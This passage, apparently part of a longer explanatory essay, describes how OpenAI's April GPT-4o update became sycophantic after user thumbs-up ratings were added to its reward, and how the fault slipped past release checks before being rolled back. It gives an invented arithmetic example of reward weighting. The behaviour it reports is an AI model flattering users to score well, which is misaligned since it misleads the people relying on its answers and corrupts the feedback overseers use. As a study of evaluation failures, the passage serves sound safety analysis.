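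The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings often identify real faults, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

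An invented example shows how new weights can have this effect even if no detector becomes less accurate. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63, but at 40% the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's usual pre-release checks did not stop the update. The model did well on most of the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy as a condition for release. A small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it, but this was a weak check because users' reactions had also supplied part of the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against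 the favourable results and released the model.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

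Restoring the old model removed this policy but did not improve the detector, which the changes that followed were meant to do. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the numerical results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release. In its earlier statement, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback from users.

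OpenAI's accounts describe an organisation that noticed a fault from a wider range of evidence and then changed what it measured. They do not suggest that individual users learned to rate flattery lower. The expert testers could sense the problem, as the reviewers in *EduPanel* often could, but OpenAI gave their impressions too little weight in its release process. A developer can therefore catch some previously undetected defects without making any rater more perceptive, by asking different people or acting on doubts it used to overrule.

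The correction was this fast partly because excessive flattery is easy to recognise once many people are using the model and comparing their experiences. A subtle mistake in a program may affect only one user, who may never trace the resulting failure to the model. Monitoring early use will find such errors much more slowly, if at all.
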